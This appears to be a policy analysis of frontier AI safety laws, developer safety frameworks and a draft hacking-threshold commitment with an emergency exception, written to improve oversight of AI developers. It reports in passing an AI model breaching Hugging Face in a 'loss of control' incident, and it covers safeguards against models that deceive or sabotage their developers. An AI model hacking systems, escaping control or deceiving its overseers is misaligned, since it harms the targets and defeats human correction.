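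| May the developer rewrite its framework? | Yes, if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days | Yes, on the same terms | Yes, on the same terms | Yes, but the duties in the Act remain |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
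| Who can enforce it | State Attorney General | State Attorney General | State Attorney General | European Commission |
| Enforcement so far | A public complaint, but no announced penalty | None, as the law starts on 1 January 2027 | Audits start in 2028 at the earliest | Power to fine began in August 2026 |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes, among other things, its capability thresholds, the protections attached to them and its use of outside testers. It also may not make materially false statements about its compliance, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith.

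The law therefore penalizes developers for breaching their commitments but lets them change those commitments if they give reasons. The 30-day deadline runs from the date of the change, so a developer could apparently relax a threshold, launch a model and give its reasons four weeks later. Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment would probably have satisfied this rule, since the company published the new text and its reasons at once.

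A fine of $1 million is 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company the law covers, and far less for the leading developers. In Obstfeld's model, a penalty restrained the government properly only when it was nearly as large as the public's total loss in an average year. An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, proposed penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of a model's computing power, and 30 percent for repeat violations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's lawmakers reduced both of their maximum penalties by nine tenths, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A court's finding that a company broke its own safety rules might hurt the company more than the fine.

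In California, the state learns more than the public does. Developers must regularly send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The state's annual reports, which begin in 2027, will give only anonymous totals for safety incidents and staff warnings. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, tips and its own suspicions.

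Tips depend on staff feeling safe to report problems. SB 53 prohibits retaliation against employees who report a serious danger or a violation to state or federal authorities, or to certain colleagues, but its new protections cover only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed this group. An engineer who trains models and notices a skipped test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

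SB 53 also did not cover the most serious incident of its first year, OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports the omission and says that the law's sponsor, Scott Wiener, considers it a mistake. The breach was probably not covered because the law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and property damage only if it exceeds $1 billion.

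New York's law, Senate bill *S. 8828*, copies most of California's text. It adds a registration requirement and an office within the Department of Financial Services that can write further rules. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The law expressly gives private citizens no right to sue. Enforcement in each of the three states therefore depends on one elected official, whereas in Germany opposition members of parliament could take the government's budget to court.

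Illinois is the first state to require audits. Large developers must hire an independent auditor to check their compliance each year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after the law first covers them, whichever is later, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Skadden. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, describes this as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that the process works. The audit would catch a developer that skipped a test its framework required, but not a framework that required too few tests.

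The developer also chooses and pays its auditor, an arrangement with a poor record in accounting. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned more from its other work for the energy company Enron than from auditing it, and approved accounts that turned out to be false. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two California laws, signed in September 2026, that will require AI auditors to register with the state and bar them from work where a financial or business interest would likely impair their objectivity. Neither law requires developers to commission an audit, though doing so may reduce a company's legal liability.

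The European Union's AI Act depends less on what a developer chooses to promise. Since August 2025, it has required companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to comply. Companies that sign it, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agree to write a safety framework, send updates to the Commission's AI Office, and proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Each company sets its own criteria for that judgement and can revise them. A company that refuses to sign the Code, as Meta did, must still obey the Act.

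The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the American approach, calling mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) also defends it, arguing that a law like SB 53 can produce evidence for better laws later, but says California needs stronger independent testing and better incident reporting. Several of the paper's contributors have since moved to AI companies or to the state office that receives the incident reports, so it reflects the views of people close to the system.

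### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The only well-known allegation of a breach under SB 53 came five weeks after the law took effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with it, describes this as the company's first launch treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI's framework required protections at that level against a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

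Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI responded by calling the wording of its framework "ambiguous". The company said it had meant to require the extra protections only when high cyber risk occurs together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in tests or in the judgement of its internal experts. OpenAI had explained its reading of the framework in the safety report that accompanied the model's launch.

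Nathan Calvin, who had read the relevant documents, wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear wording before the release. It also argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker model had outperformed all others on tests of autonomous work. OpenAI admitted that it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relies on substitute measures.

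These facts show how hard it is to prove a violation, though they do not establish one. OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and ran the tests its interpretation relied on. It told the public how it interpreted the rule when the model was already being released to customers. Even if OpenAI had always understood the rule this way, outsiders could not have known, just as the public in Canzoneri's model cannot see the central bank's forecast.

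On its face, the good-faith exception in SB 53 covers a company's statements about its compliance but not a failure to comply. OpenAI might therefore be fined even for a sincere misreading. The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Fortune (2026) reported that in July, after the Hugging Face breach, experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its protections against misaligned models for large-scale internal use.

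### Whether penalties teach developers to promise less

A company that risks a fine for breaking its own promises has a reason to make fewer of them, and SB 53 leaves plenty of room to do so. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee notes that the bill prescribes no particular standards for what developers disclose. It requires them only to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. A vague framework is easier to comply with than a strict one, and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex may encourage lawyers to prefer vague wording.

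Anthropic's conduct seems to fit the objection. Eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, the company removed its promise to pause. It also handles its legal duties in separate documents, so it can set ambitious goals in one document while the state holds it to another.

The dates suggest another explanation, however, because developers were already writing loose promises before any state could fine them for breaking strict ones. Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025, seven months before California's governor signed the bill. OpenAI's framework, in which Coggins and colleagues found no guarantee of any particular protection, dates from April 2025.

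The fine is also too small to explain much. A company that saw an even chance of breaking its promise once would expect to lose at most $500,000 in penalties, which is probably less than the promise is worth to it in recruitment alone. Lawsuits and bad publicity would cost more, so some effect is likely. Under the vetoed California bill, a company that had spent $1 billion on computing power for a model could have faced a $100 million penalty for a first violation, and would have been much more tempted to promise nothing. In New Zealand, the threat of dismissal similarly gave the central bank governor a reason to prefer a wider target.

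Larger fines for breach therefore need to come with minimum requirements for every framework. In November 2026, California published recommendations for legislation that would include safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). Until such minimum requirements exist, researchers could test the objection by repeating Coggins and colleagues' analysis on each new version of a framework and counting the actions the developer still requires of itself.

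### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

Outside evaluators directly address the problem of private information. Anthropic promised in September 2026 to admit them, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. An order by California's governor that month raised the possibility of placing state-approved verifiers inside the leading companies, according to Mondaq.

The inflation model gives a rough idea of how much such access could help. If an inspector could confirm the size of each shock and somebody held the bank to the ideal rule, the average loss would fall from 1.63 to 1.31 for the moderately tempted bank and from 3.54 to 2.63 for the strongly tempted one. Inspection therefore helps most where the temptation to break the rule is strongest.

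The gain from outside evaluation disappears if evaluators cannot disclose what they find. An evaluator bound by a confidentiality agreement can tell only the company that a model has passed a threshold, and the company may already know. Evaluators also need the company's permission to return the next year, which gives them a reason to soften bad news. Before relying on evaluators, outsiders would want to know whether the evaluators can publish without the company's approval and whether the company can dismiss them at any time.

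Even so, admitting outsiders reveals more about a developer's intentions than publishing a commitment does. Martin points out that an institution too weak to punish its members can still require a sacrifice from them when they join, which separates serious members from the rest. An honest developer that admits outsiders risks leaks and embarrassment. One that plans to break its promises also risks exposure, so it has more reason to refuse. Either kind can copy the wording of a rival's escape clause without taking any of these risks.

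On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump described it as "morally binding" and said he would appoint someone to oversee it.

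The auditor might notice a departure, but it is less clear who would punish it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes a federal government that worries about overregulation and has actively opposed states' attempts to regulate the most powerful models. A president can press companies in other ways, for instance through government contracts, but a government that wants its companies to move fast is unlikely to punish them for going ahead too soon.

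The accord's most useful feature may be that some of its promises are simple. Anyone can find out whether a company has appointed an external auditor and created the board committee, so a company that did neither would soon attract attention. Outsiders will find it much harder to judge whether the auditor is competent and what it is allowed to examine.

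## A threshold commitment with an escape clause, worked through

An external auditor can hold a developer only to the promises in its framework, so the wording of those promises is important, including the rules for exceptions and changes. A short model commitment can show how such rules might work and where they would fail.

### What current frameworks provide

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR's comparison of twelve frameworks, found conditions for halting deployment in nine and for halting development in eight. The frameworks that address non-compliance mostly leave it to the company. At G42, an Emirati AI company, a board of four company officers investigates reports of non-compliance and passes the serious ones to senior executives. OpenAI lets any employee report a possible violation and promises "appropriate and proportional corrective action", but doesn't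 specify any.

The rules on amendment are similar. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, has one of the stricter rules, which requires its board to approve any increase in its thresholds, with input from outside security and safety advisers. Google DeepMind leaves the review to its "appropriate corporate governance bodies". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties, puts its lawyers in charge of changes and has a board committee oversee the important ones. OpenAI publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days after the update, as California's law allows. None of these amendment rules sets a waiting period.

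Developers also describe their changes poorly. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of safety frameworks. Three quarters of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to a less binding document. Developers gave some explanation for eight of the revisions, but a reader could not have identified 64 percent of the changes from it, and 30 percent did not appear in it even in general terms. Weakened commitments were harder to spot than strengthened ones. Google DeepMind, for example, deleted the figure "2x" from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

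The 30 percent figure is the more reliable of the two. Language models did much of the coding, and when two other models recoded a sample, they often disagreed with the original coding about whether a change was fully or only partly announced. They agreed with it much more often about which changes were missing altogether.

### The draft

The text below is an illustration with invented numbers, and no developer has adopted it. It concerns hacking ability, and "the examiner" is a panel of three outside experts.

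1. A model reaches the threshold if, with its refusals removed, it breaks into at least 3 of 20 well-protected test networks without human guidance, or if the examiner cannot rule out that it could. The examiner keeps the networks secret. It tests every model before anyone uses it outside our sealed test environment, and again every six months.
2. If a model reaches the threshold, we will keep it in that environment, or withdraw it within seven days if it is already in use. We will hold it there until a program screens every request and a red team has tried for 30 days, and failed, to make the model attack a real target. We may replace the screening program if the examiner finds, using the same red-team test, that the replacement works at least as well.
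3. If the examiner finds a fault in its test, it will publish the fault, correct it and test the model once more. The hold continues until then.
4. We may supply a held model to at most 50 named defenders in two emergencies: an attack on hospitals or on power, water or emergency services, or a newly public flaw in software that those services use, for which no repair exists. The national cybersecurity agency must declare in writing that defenders need the model. We may start at once, but must stop after 72 hours unless two of the three examiners confirm the declaration. An emergency that we or our models caused does not count.
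5. During an exception, we will log and screen every request, protect the model's weights as before, and cut off anyone who uses the model for another purpose.
6. An exception ends after 30 days, and the hold resumes. The agency may renew it twice, each time with a new declaration that the examiner confirms.
7. We will publish every test finding, declaration and examiner's decision within 72 hours, leaving out only details that would help an attacker. The examiner may publish without our consent.
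8. We will give all revenue from an exception to an independent fund. For each 30 days, our directors and senior executives will also give up a tenth of that year's bonuses and share awards. If we break this commitment, they will give up the whole year's, and the fund will receive all revenue from the model until we comply. The fund is a party to this commitment and may sue us.
9. A looser text, or a looser reading of this one, takes effect 180 days after we publish it with a list of every change. It never applies to a model that the examiner has begun to test, or to a later model built from it. Stricter changes take effect at once.

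### Reasons for each part

The examiner sets and runs the test because, as the British and New Zealand inflation targets suggest, a rule works better when the decision-maker doesn't produce the number that triggers it. Much as the draft's "cannot rule out" wording requires, OpenAI has already treated models as past a threshold when it could not rule out that they had crossed it. It notes that some of its tests can help show that a model is below a threshold but cannot prove that it is above one. The draft requires repeat tests because better tools can draw more ability out of the same model.

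The hold starts automatically, so nobody has to order it in the week before a launch. OpenAI adopted a similar default after its models broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), staff have 30 minutes to show that a highest-priority alert from its monitoring system is a false alarm, and otherwise should pause the activity. Work on safeguards can continue during a hold. When OpenAI moved its paused work to more secure systems, it gave priority to safety and alignment research.

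Expecting an exception does not bring about any of the listed emergencies, which mostly avoids the problem Obstfeld found. The examiner confirms each emergency, much as someone other than the patient certifies the signs of illness in a psychiatric directive. Authorisation for Dutch directives is slow, so the draft lets help begin before the examiner rules. The limit of 50 users works like a cap on inflation, because it bounds the harm even if the developer has misled both the agency and the examiner.

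The clause has a 30-day limit, unlike the European Union's budget clause, which is open-ended. Each renewal requires a new declaration, following Germany's practice of holding a separate vote for each year's emergency.

The draft makes the developer give up its revenue from an exception, following the British government's letter of 1847, which made the Bank of England surrender the profit on the extra notes it issued. In Obstfeld's model, the penalty had to be large because the government decided when to use the clause. Here an agency and the examiner decide, so the cost only has to discourage the developer from lobbying for a declaration. A breach needs a much heavier penalty. If selling a model a month earlier is worth $500 million and the safeguards are four months away, the developer gains $2 billion by breaking the promise, so a fixed penalty of $100 million would be worth paying. The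 draft therefore takes the revenue, though the developer would still keep any customers it had won from rivals. Making the fund a party gives someone outside the company the right to enforce the promise.

The draft delays amendments because of two episodes. Anthropic relaxed a rule on insiders about a week before it activated the protections in question, and OpenAI published its reading of an unclear requirement only when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Under the draft, neither change could have applied to the model then being launched, unless, in OpenAI's case, the examiner found the reading no looser than the text. The delay also covers later models built from a held one, because a developer could otherwise retrain the model slightly and call it new. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* reports that OpenAI hopes to build future models from the same base as GPT-6.1 Astra,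 so this is a realistic possibility. Like Anthropic's 14-day wait, the delay is public in advance, but the company cannot end it at will.

The list of changes comes from Zhu's proposal that developers list every material change and say whether each one strengthens or weakens the commitment. California's law requires reasons for a revision but no list of what changed.

### Four cases

| Case | Is a departure allowed? | Who decides? | What would an outsider see? |
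|---|---|---|---|
| The test gave a false alarm | None is needed, because the hold ends when the corrected test clears the model | The examiner | Both scores and a description of the fault |
| A rival releases a comparable model | No | Nobody, since the list has no such trigger | The rival's model on sale and the developer's still on hold |
| A government asks for release in an emergency | Yes, if the emergency is on the list | The agency, then the examiner | The declaration, the examiner's vote, the number of users and the end date |
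| A better safeguard appears | None is needed, because the text permits a replacement | The examiner | Red-team results for both safeguards |

In the false alarm, suppose a model breaks into four test networks and the examiner then finds that it made mistakes setting up two of them. The model stays on hold while the examiner publishes the mistakes, repairs the networks and tests the model again. This time the model breaks into only one. The mistakes delay the developer's safe model by a few weeks.

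The examiner has to find the fault before it repeats the test. Suppose each test misses a dangerous model 20 percent of the time, and the errors are independent. If a developer could demand another test whenever it disliked the result, a dangerous model would get through 36 percent of the time with one repeat allowed and 59 percent with three.

When a rival releases a comparable model, the developer must still withhold its own. In this case, OpenAI's 2025 framework might allow OpenAI to loosen its safeguards if the rival's were weaker. The draft omits this exception because it can encourage the conduct that triggers it, and because the developer would be judging the rival's safeguards. The omission puts a heavy burden on developers, and some would refuse to sign without a competitor clause.

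Narrower exceptions for competition are possible. In September 2026, Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic release no new version of its two most capable lines of models until about the end of the year, unless OpenAI upgraded its own models or another developer plausibly caught up. Outsiders could easily check whether OpenAI had upgraded. But that pause was meant to slow the race, so a rival's launch would defeat its purpose. A hold under the draft still prevents the held model from doing harm, even if a rival launches.

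*Safety Security Framework* (2025), a sample framework from METR, has another narrow exception, which drops the duty to protect a model's weights if the model is inferior to an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. This is sensible because a thief would gain little from the weaker model. However, a company that publishes open-weight models could trigger the exception itself. The draft could borrow the exception if it counted only other companies' models.

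Whether the clause covers a government request depends on why the government wants the model. If criminals have shut down several hospitals and the cybersecurity agency declares that defenders need the model, the developer may supply it that day. The clause does not cover a request made because a foreign company is ahead, or one made to attack somebody else's networks. The developer may refuse even a request that the clause covers. A government with the legal power to order a release could still do so, whatever the developer had promised, but outsiders would then see an order instead of a declaration.

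In the last case, researchers find a way to remove hacking knowledge from a model, which may make it unnecessary to screen requests. OpenAI estimates that its own monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed for the work it monitors, so developers will be tempted to call a cheaper safeguard a better one. The examiner therefore compares the two methods. Attackers have also had less time to study the new method, so a cautious examiner might require both safeguards to run together for a month.

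The same question arose on a smaller scale when Anthropic replaced its placeholder tests. The draft provides for replacements in advance, so improving a test does not count as a breach.

### Objections

The closed list will miss some emergencies. Suppose a software fault, rather than an attack, shuts down a country's telephone network, and a held model could find the fault. Telephone networks are not on the list, and an amendment would take 180 days and would not cover that model. Adding "or a similar emergency" would let the developer argue for any exception it wanted. A small allowance that requires no reason would be safer, such as seven days of access once a year for ten users approved by the examiner. This allowance would help in a short crisis but not in a long one.

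The list also excludes emergencies that the developer's own models cause. This keeps the developer from creating its own trigger, but it could leave hospitals without their best defence against an escaped model. That risk is real enough to plan for. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general has sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The draft could instead allow the exception and double the payment, which I expect most hospitals would prefer.

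Capture of the examiner is harder to prevent. If each of the three panel members independently had a 20 percent chance of siding with the developer regardless of the evidence, a majority would do so about 10 percent of the time. But the members would probably not be independent, since few organisations can do this work and they need the same companies' cooperation. OpenAI has signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. These agreements give the evaluators a good deal of access, but OpenAI chose them, and ITPro notes that the main audience for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers.

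An industry body could appoint the panel instead. Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up such a body by early 2027, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would keep a single developer from choosing its own examiner, but three competitors who all want to launch might prefer a lenient examiner. Fixed terms, payment in advance and the right to publish would reduce the risk of capture but not eliminate it.

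Delay can also do harm. The emergency clause covers the most urgent cases, and the sealed environment lets safety research continue, but people who would have benefited from a safe model still have to wait for it. The harm is greater if the threshold is badly chosen. If the test works as intended but a threshold of 3 networks out of 20 turns out to be far too strict, the examiner has no fault to correct, and the developer must hold back every model it has begun to test until the safeguards are ready.

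A shorter delay would reduce this harm but make it easier to abandon a promise before its threshold is met. Even 180 days might not have preserved Anthropic's pause commitment. The change the company announced on 24 February 2026 would have taken effect on 23 August, before it declared its threshold for AI research met in November. The delay would still have given staff and campaigners six months to object or leave. A one-year delay would have kept the old commitment in force until February 2027, but it would also have bound Anthropic to the security standard that Karnofsky thought was out of its reach. No length of delay can both stop a developer from escaping a good promise and let it correct a bad one quickly.

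Small firms have the most serious complaint. The payments scale with revenue, and several firms could share an examiner, but a hold takes as long for a small company as for a large one. During a hold, a large developer can keep selling its older models, but a start-up with one product and six months of cash might fail. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) raises a similar concern about milder measures, warning that delaying development or deployment until a company complies in every area could add significantly to the company's costs and reduce its staff's support for reviews.

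A start-up could license the held model to a larger company that has the safeguards, though this would strengthen the market leaders. Exempting small firms would let them survive, but criminals could do as much damage with a small firm's model as with a large firm's. The draft does not solve this problem. A start-up that expects to reach the threshold would probably not sign, and the model by Cukierman and colleagues suggests that a large developer would accept heavy penalties only if it thought it was unlikely to incur them.
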